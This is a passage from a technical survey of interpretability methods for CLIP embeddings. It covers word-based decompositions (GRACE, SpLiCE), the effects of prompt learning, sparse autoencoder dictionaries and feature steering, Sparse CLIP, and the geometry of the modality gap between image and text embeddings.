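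Peirone and colleagues tested GRACE and SpLiCE on 610 pairs of videos that people had rated for similarity in five respects, such as location and main action. They compared the word weights of the two videos in each pair and computed the rank correlation between the results and the human ratings (100 would be perfect agreement). GRACE averaged 56.3 and SpLiCE 50.9. GRACE's largest leads were on main subjects (60.9 against 47.7) and location (56.3 against 43.7), while SpLiCE was better on main objects (62.1 against 58.6).

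GRACE's advantage over SpLiCE depends on the test. When the researchers instead compared each rebuilt video embedding with the other video's caption, SpLiCE did better, scoring 44.7 to GRACE's 41.5. GRACE's score also fell from 56.3 to 51.0 when its vocabulary shrank from 2,139 words to 700, a drop about as large as its lead over SpLiCE.

GRACE's advantage is clearer for faithfulness, which measures how closely predictions from the rebuilt embeddings match those from the originals. The table's first two rows cover videos, encoded with Perception Encoder, a CLIP-style model. The last two cover pictures, encoded with CLIP's ViT-B/32.

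| Task | Original score | SpLiCE score | GRACE score | SpLiCE faithfulness | GRACE faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among five videos (EgoMCQ) | 84.9 | 79.0 | 81.4 | 70.4 | 77.9 |
| Recognizing actions (Charades-Ego) | 31.3 | 26.9 | 26.0 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | 61.9 | 42.9 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 60.2 |
| Ranking the right COCO caption first | 51.9 | 32.3 | 41.8 | 38.1 | 54.8 |

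GRACE had trained on ImageNet images and their class labels, which may have helped it in the third row. It still scored 47.4 there with words from LAION captions, so the choice of vocabulary doesn't explain its lead. The rebuilt embeddings are still far from a full substitute for the originals.

The orthogonal matrix is a compromise between faithfulness and agreement with human ratings. Using no matrix raised human agreement from 51.0 to 53.9 with the 700-word vocabulary, but lowered faithfulness on EgoMCQ from 77.9 to 67.1. An unrestricted matrix raised faithfulness to 79.9 but lowered human agreement to 48.3. Giving the method more freedom to move the word vectors improves the rebuilt embedding but makes the weights less like a description a person would give.

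Some of GRACE's lists are odd. On ImageNet, the strongest word for rickshaws is "tokyo", and "casio g" appears for cassette players and oscilloscopes as well as digital watches. Peirone and colleagues also cite as an advantage that deleting GRACE's top word hardly changes the similarity of two videos, while SpLiCE's score drops sharply. This could equally mean that any single word on GRACE's lists has little effect. Peirone and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link between the words and the model's behavior.

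### Word lists before and after prompt learning

The same technique can describe text embeddings. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) applies it to CoOp, which adapts CLIP to a task by replacing the words "A photo of a" with learned vectors. The vectors don't form a readable sentence, so it is hard to tell what CoOp has changed. Kamiya and colleagues rebuilt each class's text embedding from 10,000 LAION words, before and after training on 16 pictures per class.

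On average over 11 datasets, only 1.6 of the ten strongest words stayed in the top ten after training, and 6.8 fell below rank 100. The change was largest on EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, where only 0.3 of the ten words stayed in the top ten and accuracy rose by 60.3 points. For its class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" were replaced by "defend" and "baseman". For a Fiat convertible, "fiat" and "convertible" stayed near the top, but "typewriter" moved up. Datasets whose word weights changed more tended to gain more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.64, but this is based on only 11 datasets and may depend heavily on EuroSAT.

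These lists are weak evidence that CoOp taught CLIP to associate farmland with baseball. Kamiya and colleagues used a setting that rebuilds the learned embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Each list at that setting contains about 450 words, so the top ten are a small part of the description. The Lasso can also swap a word for one with a similar embedding when its input changes slightly. Kamiya and colleagues warn that this instability, rather than CoOp, may cause some of the turnover. Repeating the analysis on slightly altered copies of the original embeddings would show how much turnover to expect without any learning.

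The strange words may also mean that the learned embeddings lie outside the region where ordinary phrases are found. CoOp's training rewards only correct classification, and a direction that separates crop land from pasture in satellite pictures doesn't have to match any word. The Lasso would still return a list, because it builds the closest match it can from the words available.

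## Learning a dictionary of concepts with sparse autoencoders

SpLiCE can describe a picture only with words from a vocabulary chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns its own dictionary from CLIP's vectors, without labels or text. It rebuilds each vector from a few dictionary entries, called features. Researchers then use pictures or words to work out what each feature stands for.

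### How an SAE rebuilds a vector

An encoder turns a vector $x$ into one activation per feature. A decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

ReLU sets negative activations to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The dictionary often has 8 to 64 times as many features as $x$ has dimensions. The reasoning is that a single picture contains few concepts, but all pictures together contain far more concepts than the 768 dimensions of $x$, which means many concepts have to share dimensions.

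Training needs a rule that keeps most activations at zero. The older rule, called an L1 penalty, works like the Lasso in SpLiCE and penalizes the sum of the activations:

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

The top-k rule instead keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A variant applies the limit to a whole batch, so a crowded picture can use more features than a simple one.

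In an invented example, "dog" has the direction (1, 0), "beach" has the direction (0, 1), and the vector is (3, 1). Activations of 3 and 1 would rebuild it exactly. With an L1 penalty and $\lambda=1$, the loss is lowest at 2.5 and 0.5, so the penalty halves the weaker activation. Top-k with $k=1$ removes "beach". *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) criticizes L1 for understating activations and top-k for imposing the same number of features on every input.

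### Where the SAE is attached

An SAE trained on the final embedding learns directions in the shared space, so researchers can compare its features directly with text embeddings. An SAE trained on the class token at an inner layer can find information before later layers transform it, but its directions lie in a different space. An SAE trained on the patch tokens also shows where in the image a feature is active.

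In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of a ViT-B/32. Each image patch typically activated 300 to 700 features, with patches near the center activating more. The class token activated few features until about layers 6 and 7. Tokens in the language model GPT-2 activate only 20 to 50 features on average, and Joseph and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model process information differently. But the number of active features depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty, and the GPT-2 SAEs came from a separate project, so part of the difference may come from training choices.

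Lim and colleagues also trained an SAE, PatchSAE, on patches. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) reports that Lim's group sorted the features by how they respond across a class and across a whole dataset, and removed features to test their influence on classification.

### Naming features after training

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on CLIP's image embeddings of CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. They named each feature after whichever of the 20,000 most common English words had the text embedding with the highest cosine similarity to the feature's direction. They then trained a linear classifier on the feature activations. The table gives the classifier's accuracy for ViT-B/16.

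| Method | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification | 68.6% | 41.2% | 68.7% |
| Linear classifier on the embedding | 80.2% | 55.1% | 83.1% |
| Linear classifier on SAE features | 79.5% | 55.1% | 82.1% |

The features preserve nearly all the information that a linear classifier can use. As in other concept bottleneck models, the classifier's accuracy is not evidence that the features are named correctly, because the classifier never uses the names.

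Rao and colleagues tested the names separately in a survey with 22 responses. Participants saw the pictures that most strongly activated each of 15 features, and rated whether the pictures shared a concept and whether the name fitted it. The features scored higher on both questions than nine single coordinates of the embedding. Ratings were lower for features whose directions were far from any word, so a low cosine similarity is some evidence of a bad name.

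The vocabulary also limits how accurately features can be named. Two features were both called "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those two phrases to the vocabulary gave each feature the right name. Removing "bridges" instead gave them the names "prague" and "lisbon", cities with famous arch and suspension bridges, respectively. A wrong name can therefore be mistaken for a surprising discovery about what CLIP associates with a city.

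A test on Waterbirds gives better evidence that the names fit the features. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier limited to ten features on pictures in which every bird appeared on its usual background. They sorted the features by name into bird features, such as "gull" and "sparrow", and others, such as "beach" and "forest".

| Features used | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | All test pictures |
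|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 71.3% | 57.5% | 82.8% |
| Five bird features | 86.6% | 71.3% | 89.4% |
| Five other features | 28.5% | 28.8% | 60.8% |

Removing five features helped or harmed the classifier depending on what their names meant, which would be unlikely if the names were random. However, the features were no better than CLIP's ordinary comparison with text at detecting labelled properties of scenes. On the SUN Attributes dataset, predicted and true attributes overlapped by 18.3% with the SAE and 22.0% with text embeddings.

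### Measuring whether a feature has one meaning

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a monosemanticity score that needs no names. It measures how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to one another. If $\tilde a_n$ is the feature's activation on picture $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of two pictures according to another image encoder, the score is the weighted average

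$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

This follows the paper's description. The printed equation divides by the number of pairs, which could not produce the reported scores.

For example, suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on each of two parrot images and 0.2 on an image of a ruler. The parrot images have a similarity of 0.9 with each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 with the ruler image. The parrot pair gets a weight of 1 and the other two pairs get 0.2 each, so the score is 0.94/1.4 = 0.67. A plain average of the three similarities would be 0.37.

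Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on the class token and the final embedding of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, using ImageNet images and about 20 active features per image. Their scores are based on image similarity, measured with DINOv2. The best single coordinate of the original vectors scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored at least 0.57 in every dictionary and 1.00 in the largest ones.

These maximum scores exaggerate the improvement. A dictionary with tens of thousands of features has many chances to produce a very high score, and a feature that responds only to a few near-identical pictures would easily get one. The average coordinate scored 0.0135, while the average feature scored between 0.03 and 0.06 at layer 11 and between 0.12 and 0.23 in the last layers and the finished embedding.

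Even the averages partly reflect how often a feature is active. An SAE feature is zero for most pictures, which then drop out of the average. An original coordinate is rarely near its minimum, so almost every picture gets a substantial weight, and the score comes out close to the average similarity of all pictures. The coordinates' scores therefore hardly differ, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003. Keeping only each coordinate's strongest activations would make the comparison fairer. Rao and colleagues' survey partly answers this objection, because it compared only the top pictures for both features and coordinates, and the features still did better.

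Pach and colleagues tested the score with 71 people and 1,000 pairs of features or coordinates. For each pair, people chose which of two sets of 16 top pictures looked more focused on one thing. The majority chose the higher-scoring set 79% of the time. This fell to 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and rose above 90% when they differed by more than 0.5. The score therefore predicts which pictures people find alike. This isn't quite the same as having one meaning, since a feature for writing would get a low score, as it does with the Clarity Score.

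Sparser dictionaries score higher but lose more of the original embedding. With one active feature per picture, the average score was 0.37 and the SAE explained 31% of the variance in the embeddings. With 50 active features, the average fell to 0.07 and the explained variance rose to 75%.

### When a narrow feature replaces a broad one

A feature for dogs may not activate on poodles if the dictionary also has a feature for poodles. This problem is called feature absorption, and the sparsity rule encourages it. Suppose "dog" has the direction (1, 0), the special properties of poodles have the direction (0, 1), and a picture of a poodle has the vector (1, 1). Using both features gives an L1 penalty of 2 with $\lambda=1$. A single poodle feature along (1, 1) reconstructs the vector just as well with an activation of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41. The SAE can therefore reduce its loss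 by including the "dog" direction in the poodle feature, and anyone who used the dog feature to count dogs would then miss the poodles.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that in a toy model, a plain SAE's broad features did not fire when the narrower features under them did. The toy data had only 20 dimensions and a known hierarchy, so the result doesn't show how common this is in CLIP.

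Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka SAEs, are meant to reduce absorption. In Pach and colleagues' version, the SAE is trained to reconstruct the vector from the first small group of features alone, from the first two groups together, and so on. The first group is too small to have a separate feature for every breed, so it reconstructs vectors better with a dog feature that also fires on poodles.

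Pach and colleagues checked for such a hierarchy using iNaturalist, a dataset of animals, plants and other organisms. For each feature, they measured how far down the biological family tree the pictures that activated it most still shared an ancestor. The average depths were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06, ordered from the group of features meant to be broadest to the one meant to be narrowest. Later groups tend to be more specific, but the difference is small, and the first group, which has only three features, is more specific than the second.

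Zaigrajew and colleagues nest the number of active features instead of the dictionary. During training, their SAE rebuilds every embedding several times, with $k$ doubling each time:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\|x-\hat x_{k_i}\|^2$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ can be equal or can favor small $k$. After training, the SAE can drop the limit and use every feature with a positive activation. The table compares SAEs with 6,144 features, trained on CLIP's image embeddings and tested on ImageNet. The number of active features is calculated from the reported share of zeros. The last column shows how often a classifier gave the same label to the original and rebuilt embeddings.

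| SAE | Active features per picture | Variance not explained | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, $\lambda=0.003$ | about 2,160 | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| Top-k, $k=64$ | about 310 | 17.2% | 93.0% |
| Top-k, $k=256$ | about 610 | 1.1% | 98.7% |
| Nested, favoring small $k$ | about 1,050 | 0.7% | 98.7% |
| Nested, equal weights | about 1,550 | 0.2% | 99.5% |

Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the nested SAE as the best compromise between sparsity and fidelity. It uses fewer features than the L1 version for similar fidelity. But 1,050 active features are more than the 768 numbers in the ViT-L/14 embedding, so near-perfect reconstruction is not surprising. That is also too many features for anyone to read in full. The top-k rows also show more active features than $k$, which suggests that the test lifted their limit too.

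Researchers can currently name only a small share of these features with confidence. In one nested SAE, Zaigrajew and colleagues found 140 named concepts that passed their checks, about 2% of its 6,144 features. They point out that some features may not match any simple concept in the vocabulary, so the rest may have meanings that the method can't name.

The named features are still useful for testing other models. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a gender classifier on CLIP embeddings of celebrity portraits, then increased the strength of individual features in an embedding. Increasing "bearded" or "glasses" moved the prediction towards male, and increasing "blonde" moved it towards female.

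### Changing the output with one feature

A feature that represents a concept should change CLIP's answers when someone turns it up. Joseph and colleagues tested this by setting one feature to an activation of 150 on all patches and comparing CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words before and after. Their steerability score adds up the squared changes. If steering moves almost all the probability onto $n$ words in equal shares, the score is about

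$$n\cdot\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^2=\frac{1}{n}$$

They call a feature steerable if it scores above 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than ten words. At layer 11, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features passed, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability onto a single word, such as "dragon". The score doesn't measure whether the words are related, so a feature that raised the probability of both "carrot" and "organization" could pass.

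The sampled features gave strong control over about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for single coordinates of the residual stream. This advantage comes from the size of the dictionary: a quarter of each was sampled, which meant about 12,000 features and 192 coordinates. The average coordinate therefore strongly controlled more words than the average feature. Joseph and colleagues also acknowledge that an activation of 150 may push the network far outside its normal range.

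Switching features off had mixed results. Removing features that were more active on blond people, to make gender classification less dependent on hair color, raised worst-group accuracy from 77.8% to 81.1%. Removing coordinates chosen in the same way gave at most 78.9%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% when other groups were allowed to lose up to four points. As a defense against typographic attacks, removing 495 of the 49,152 features in the last layer raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 66% to 72% and lowered it on ImageNet by 0.7 points.

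Pach and colleagues steered a multimodal language model, LLaVA, by changing features of its CLIP encoder. When they turned up a "pencil" feature and asked for a love poem, LLaVA wrote one about pencils. In a larger test, they turned up 1,000 features one at a time and asked LLaVA to describe a white image in one word. The CLIP similarity between that word and the feature's top pictures rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of ImageNet pictures and class names score 0.185 and correct pairs score 0.283, so steering had a clear average effect but did not always produce the intended word.

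*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) strengthens the SAE features already active in an image to improve zero-shot classification. This steering can lower accuracy when the SAE reconstructs the images poorly, so the method includes a check that turns steering off in such cases.

### Features that carry information about the whole picture

Some features are active on patches whose content they don't describe. In April 2026, Ro and colleagues proposed a test that separates these from local features. The test enlarges a picture slightly and takes two crops, shifted by one patch in each direction. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but their positions and surroundings differ a little.

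For each feature, the test compares the activation maps on the shared patches and measures how far the activation must move to turn one map into the other. The Contextual Dependency Score is this distance divided by the diagonal of the grid, averaged over the five pictures that activate the feature most. A feature for fur that stays on the fur scores low, while a feature that jumps from one patch of sky to another scores high.

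In three OpenAI models, between 15% and 32% of features had high scores. These features were mainly active on the high-norm patches that large vision transformers use to store information about the whole image. In ViT-L/14, their average combined activation was 172 on high-norm patches and 3 on others. The locations where such a feature is active would therefore be a poor basis for naming it.

Ro and colleagues then subtracted each group's part of the reconstruction from the patch vectors and trained linear classifiers on the remainder. Segmentation, or labelling every pixel, tests whether local information remains.

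| Model and features removed | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation overlap |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, none | 74.8% | 25.9% |
| ViT-B/16, global | 75.5% | 26.0% |
| ViT-B/16, local | 64.9% | 11.7% |
| ViT-L/14, none | 80.8% | 26.7% |
| ViT-L/14, global | 81.3% | 26.4% |
| ViT-L/14, local | 78.3% | 13.9% |

Removing the local features halved segmentation performance. This evidence is limited because the local group contains 71% to 85% of the dictionary in these two models, and the comparison doesn't include random groups of the same size. The ImageNet result for ViT-L/14 is more striking, since removing 85% of the features lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. But subtracting a reconstruction leaves behind whatever the SAE didn't reconstruct, and the classifier could have used that too.

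### Whether the dictionary is the right one

Two SAEs trained on the same vectors can find different features. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) note that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or the random starting point can produce very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction error. They also cite a finding that random dictionaries can get similar scores on automatic tests of interpretability.

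Reconstruction accuracy alone can't determine which dictionary to choose. Suppose a set of pictures shows red balls, red cubes, blue balls and blue cubes, and each picture's vector is the sum of a color vector and a shape vector. One dictionary has the features "red", "blue", "ball" and "cube", and uses two per picture. Another has one feature for each combination and uses one per picture. Both have four features and reconstruct every vector exactly, but the sparsity rule favors the second, while most people would probably choose the first.

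One proposed remedy, archetypal analysis, requires every feature's direction to be a weighted average of real vectors from the data. This rules out many arbitrary solutions and should make dictionaries more stable, but a stable dictionary may still lack the expected concepts. In the example, all four combinations meet the requirement, while a pure "red" vector without any shape does not.

Rocchi and colleagues instead compare the dictionary with concepts that people have chosen. They start from the concept cone, which is the set of all vectors that a dictionary can build without negative weights:

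$$\mathcal{C}_D=\Big\{\sum_i \alpha_i D_i \;:\; \alpha_i\ge 0\Big\}$$

With the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). A concept bottleneck model, trained with human labels, learns a direction for each chosen concept. If these directions lie in or near the SAE's cone, and each can be built from a few features, the dictionary has recovered concepts that people expected to find. This is only a partial check, because the dictionary may also contain many other concepts.

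The second condition is essential because several thousand random vectors in 768 dimensions would almost certainly have a cone that covers the whole space. Containing the human concepts therefore proves nothing by itself. Rocchi and colleagues use several measures, including the number of features needed and whether the activations agree, and argue that none is sufficient alone. They report the best agreement with human concepts at an intermediate level of sparsity. That agreement still depends on the labels people chose, and a dictionary could describe the network well without matching them.

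Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, question whether a larger dictionary is necessary. Their method, CEDAR, rotates the embedding so that a few coordinates hold most of its length, and names each new axis after the nearest word. The rotation is reversible, so information is lost only when the user drops the small coordinates. In user studies, people preferred CEDAR's words to those of Zaigrajew and colleagues' nested SAE and selected more of them as relevant. Those studies used embeddings from CoCa, a related model, so the advantage may not carry over to CLIP.

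However, a rotation gives ViT-L/14 only 768 axes. Like the SVD directions of a head, these axes are all perpendicular, and a name describes only one end of each. SAEs avoid both weaknesses.

### Building sparsity into CLIP's training

An SAE approximates a model that has already been trained. *Sparse CLIP*, published in January 2026, avoids this by training a new CLIP whose own embeddings are sparse. Qin and colleagues made two main changes to a ViT-L/14 model. They made the embedding 72 times as large, with 55,296 numbers, and applied ReLU so that none of these could be negative. They trained the model with the usual contrastive loss and no decoder.

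The embeddings are sparse partly because they cannot contain negative numbers. Two such embeddings have a dot product of zero only if they share no active feature, so the loss can push mismatched pairs apart by giving them different features. Enlarging the embedding provides enough features for this. In small trials, using ReLU without enlarging the embedding reduced accuracy. Explicit L1 or top-k rules also did worse than ReLU, perhaps because they forced sparsity too early. Qin and colleagues also made the embeddings sparser by lowering the maximum value of the temperature $t$.

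The full-size models trained on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. The table compares two of them with a dense model.

| Measurement | Dense | Sparse | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active share of the embedding | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| Average of six general classification tests | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Average of six fine-grained tests | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
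| Right COCO picture ranked first | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Right COCO caption ranked first | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

Sparsity thus does little harm to classification and sometimes helps, but it makes retrieval worse. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models mostly represent an image's main subject, while COCO captions often mention several subjects. The larger output layer also gives the image encoder 14% more parameters, which may have caused the gains.

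Sparse CLIP compares its features with those of existing SAEs using Clarity, a measure of interpretability from Dreyer and colleagues (2025) that takes the unweighted average similarity between the pictures that activate a feature. On ImageNet, its sparser model scored 0.559 and two public SAEs scored 0.519 and 0.521, against a baseline of 0.485 for the dataset. The lead is consistent across two datasets, but the models and their training data also differ, which could explain some of the gap. Most of Sparse CLIP's features respond to both images and text, unlike many SAE features.

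Because the features are part of the model, Qin and colleagues could follow them through training. One feature first responded to red fruits and various creatures, then to rose hips, and finally to the dog rose, the plant that bears them. Another changed from "goatee" to Ryan Gosling and then to David Beckham. A feature's meaning can change completely during training, but it's unclear whether such changes improve performance or are partly random.

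Qin and colleagues also trained a multimodal language model on the sparse embeddings. Switching off the features for one object's name and turning up those for another usually moved the answer towards the second object. Changing one or two features worked best, since changing more at high strength often produced abnormally long, broken answers. They caution that findings from their newly trained models don't transfer directly to existing dense CLIP models.

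## Why image and text embeddings lie apart, and which concepts they share

CLIP embeds a photograph of a dog some distance from the caption "a dog", although its training pulls the two together. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy two regions of the shared space that don't overlap. They named this separation the modality gap and measured it as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. For 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO, the distance was 0.82, in a space where every embedding has length 1.

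CLIP's image and text embeddings each occupy a narrow region, which Liang and colleagues describe as a cone. The average cosine similarity between final-layer vectors was 0.47 for pairs of COCO photographs in the vision transformer and 0.51 for pairs of captions in the text encoder. Unrelated directions in a 512-dimensional space would have a similarity close to zero.

### Initialization, the loss and incomplete captions

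The gap exists before training starts. Liang and colleagues found that a ResNet with random weights gave different pictures almost the same output, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between pairs. The outputs therefore lie in a narrow cone, and this also happened when the input was random noise. Each of 25 random initializations produced a cone in a different place, so two untrained encoders will almost certainly start apart, even if they process the same data.

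To see how much of the final gap comes from initialization, they trained two models on COCO. One began with the usual gap of 1.19 and ended at 1.30. For the other, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, which reduced the initial gap to 0.04, but the gap still grew to 0.75. Initialization affects the size of the final gap in this small experiment, but training can also create a gap when there is almost none at the start.

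A gap between image and text embeddings can lower the contrastive loss when the scale $t$, which multiplies the similarities, is high. Liang and colleagues, who use the temperature $1/t$ instead, shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other and recomputed the loss. At CLIP's learned value of $t=100$, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82. At lower values of $t$, closing the gap reduced the loss. Fine-tuning CLIP with $t=10$ or $t=1$ also closed the gap or greatly reduced it.

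A likely reason is that a gap makes the model less confident. An embedding has a fixed length, so the more of it lies along an axis that separates images from texts, the less is left for content, and the differences between captions in their similarity to an image shrink. Suppose a gap shrinks every difference from 0.05 to 0.03. With $t=100$ and two captions to choose from, an image closer to the wrong caption adds 5.01 to the loss without the gap and 3.05 with it. An image closer to the right caption adds 0.01 without the gap and 0.05 with it. The gap therefore lowers the total loss even with 46 correct matches per mistake. With $t=10$, it does so only with fewer than 1.5. In Liang and colleagues' simulation, with six image-text pairs on a sphere, closing the gap raised the loss only when some pairs were mismatched.

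*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the gap between image and text embeddings to captions that leave out much of what the image shows. A photograph may contain a dog, a red ball, a beach and a cloudy sky, while its caption mentions only the dog. The image encoder can't predict which details the caption will include, so it can't match the caption's embedding exactly. Once the matching pairs are as close as this uncertainty allows, the model can lower the loss further only by pushing mismatched pairs apart. Since the loss compares images only with texts, this pushes the image embeddings away from the text embeddings.

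They tested this with pictures of handwritten digits that varied in color, size, thickness and other properties. They kept the pictures the same and varied how many of these properties the captions named, from one to all. The gap shrank as the captions named more properties, and with complete captions, training closed even a large initial gap. Similarly, when they trained CLIP models on the web images of CC12M, removing half or three quarters of each caption widened the gap.

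Schrodi and colleagues also took a model trained on full captions and fine-tuned it on quarter captions, which make the right match less certain. The gap grew much more when they froze $t$ than when they let it train. Both versions ended up about equally uncertain, so widening the gap seems to be another way for CLIP to make its predictions less certain.

*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) argues that the gap can arise without incomplete or mismatched data. It reports that a gap remained after training in an idealized setting without the causes that earlier work had proposed, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. This is hard to reconcile with the digit experiment, where the same kind of training closed the gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that most of these explanations rest on numerical examples with few data pairs. The caption experiments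 are the strongest evidence for a cause in real models, because they changed only the captions and included web images. But CC12M is much smaller than CLIP's training set, so it is still unknown how much each cause contributes to the gap in the original model.

### The shape of the two regions

Levi and Gilboa (2025) give a more detailed picture than two cones. According to the summary in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), the image embeddings lie near the surface of one ellipsoid and the text embeddings near the surface of another. Each ellipsoid is centered near the average of its own embeddings, away from the origin.

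Hollowness can arise simply from the number of dimensions. If 768 coordinates vary independently by similar amounts, almost every point lies at nearly the same distance from the center, because the large and small values average out. The stretched shape and the position of the center tell us more. The stretching means that embeddings vary more along some directions than others. An embedding's average dot product with the others in its group equals its dot product with the group's mean, and this isn't zero because the center is away from the origin. Typical pictures can therefore lie close to the mean direction and unusual ones further from it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, describe the double ellipsoid as separating common concepts from rare ones.

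Yu and colleagues argue that a single smooth cloud is too simple a model even for the embeddings of one modality. They rescale the space so that no direction dominates, then model the embeddings as a mixture of clusters on a sphere, each with its own center and spread. A rare but ordinary subject can then have its own cluster, instead of counting as abnormal because it is far from the overall mean.

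### What an offset does to rankings and to word lists

A gap between image and text embeddings can leave CLIP's choice of caption unchanged and still ruin an attempt to rebuild an image's embedding from the embeddings of words. In an invented example, the first two coordinates of the shared space stand for "dog" and "beach", and the third separates the modalities, with a value of 0.6 for every image and −0.6 for every text. A picture of a dog on a beach has the embedding (0.64, 0.48, 0.6).

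| Text | Embedding | Dot product with the picture | Weight in the rebuilt picture | Dot product after centering | Weight after centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.8 |
| "beach" | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.02 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.6 |

The third coordinate lowers both dot products by 0.36, so "dog" still has the higher one. But the best reconstruction with non-negative weights uses a little "dog" and no "beach". Adding "beach" would reduce the error in the second coordinate but increase the error in the third by more. The best reconstruction has a cosine similarity of only 0.15 with the picture.

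Mean-centering subtracts the average image embedding $\mu_I$ from every image embedding and the average text embedding $\mu_T$ from every text embedding. If the first two coordinates average zero in both groups, this removes the third coordinate and changes nothing else. The weights 0.8 and 0.6 then reconstruct the picture's embedding exactly, which is why SpLiCE centers its vectors first.

Centering can also change rankings, as multiplying out the centered score shows:

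$$(x-\mu_I)\cdot(t-\mu_T)=x\cdot t-\mu_I\cdot t-x\cdot\mu_T+\mu_I\cdot\mu_T$$

For a given image $x$, the last two terms are the same for every text $t$, so they don't affect which text scores highest. The term $\mu_I\cdot t$ is the text's average similarity to all images, so centering removes the advantage of a text that is similar to every image. In the example, this term is −0.36 for both texts, so centering doesn't change their order. If the embedding of "beach" were (0, 0.93, −0.36) instead, "beach" would score higher than "dog" before centering (0.23 against 0.15), but "dog" would score higher after it (0.51 against 0.45).

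In real models, most of the offset lies along a single direction. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, tested CLIP and SigLIP encoders in 23 combinations of model and dataset. The direction in which all the embeddings together vary most accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the mean image and text embeddings. The offset also involves few of CLIP's original coordinates, and Schrodi and colleagues could separate images from texts perfectly with just two.

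The two groups differ by more than the offset. Dhimoïla and colleagues centered CLIP's embeddings so that the groups' averages coincided, then tried to tell texts from images. A linear classifier did no better than guessing, but a test based on each embedding's distance to its tenth-nearest image was still 99% accurate, so the groups differed in how their embeddings were distributed.

### Whether both sides use the same directions

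Schrodi and colleagues found evidence that a picture and its caption differ by more than a constant offset, so centering the embeddings may not make each concept direction the same for images and texts. They ranked each class's nearest neighbors, once among the average image embeddings of the classes and once among the text embeddings. On subsets of ImageNet, the two rankings disagreed about roughly half of all pairs, as often as two random rankings would. This result is surprisingly extreme for encoders that were trained to match each other, and it would be worth checking with other measures.

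Researchers can test more directly whether images and text share a concept by training one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on both kinds of embedding and checking whether, for example, its "dog" feature responds to both. Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) found that most features respond to only one modality, but that many of these point in nearly the same direction as a feature for the other modality. They found these pairs using a bridge score, which multiplies how strongly two features are active together on matching images and captions by the cosine similarity of their directions. CLIP could therefore have nearly the same direction for dogs in both modalities, even though the SAE has a separate dog feature for each.

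The SAE's sparsity rule favors separate features for images and text. In the example above, a picture of nothing but a dog is (0.8, 0, 0.6), and the caption "dog" is (0.8, 0, −0.6). A dictionary with a separate dog feature for each modality needs only one active feature per input, while one with a shared dog feature needs a second active feature for the offset. The constant that an SAE adds to every reconstruction doesn't remove this need, because it can't match both the image average and the text average.

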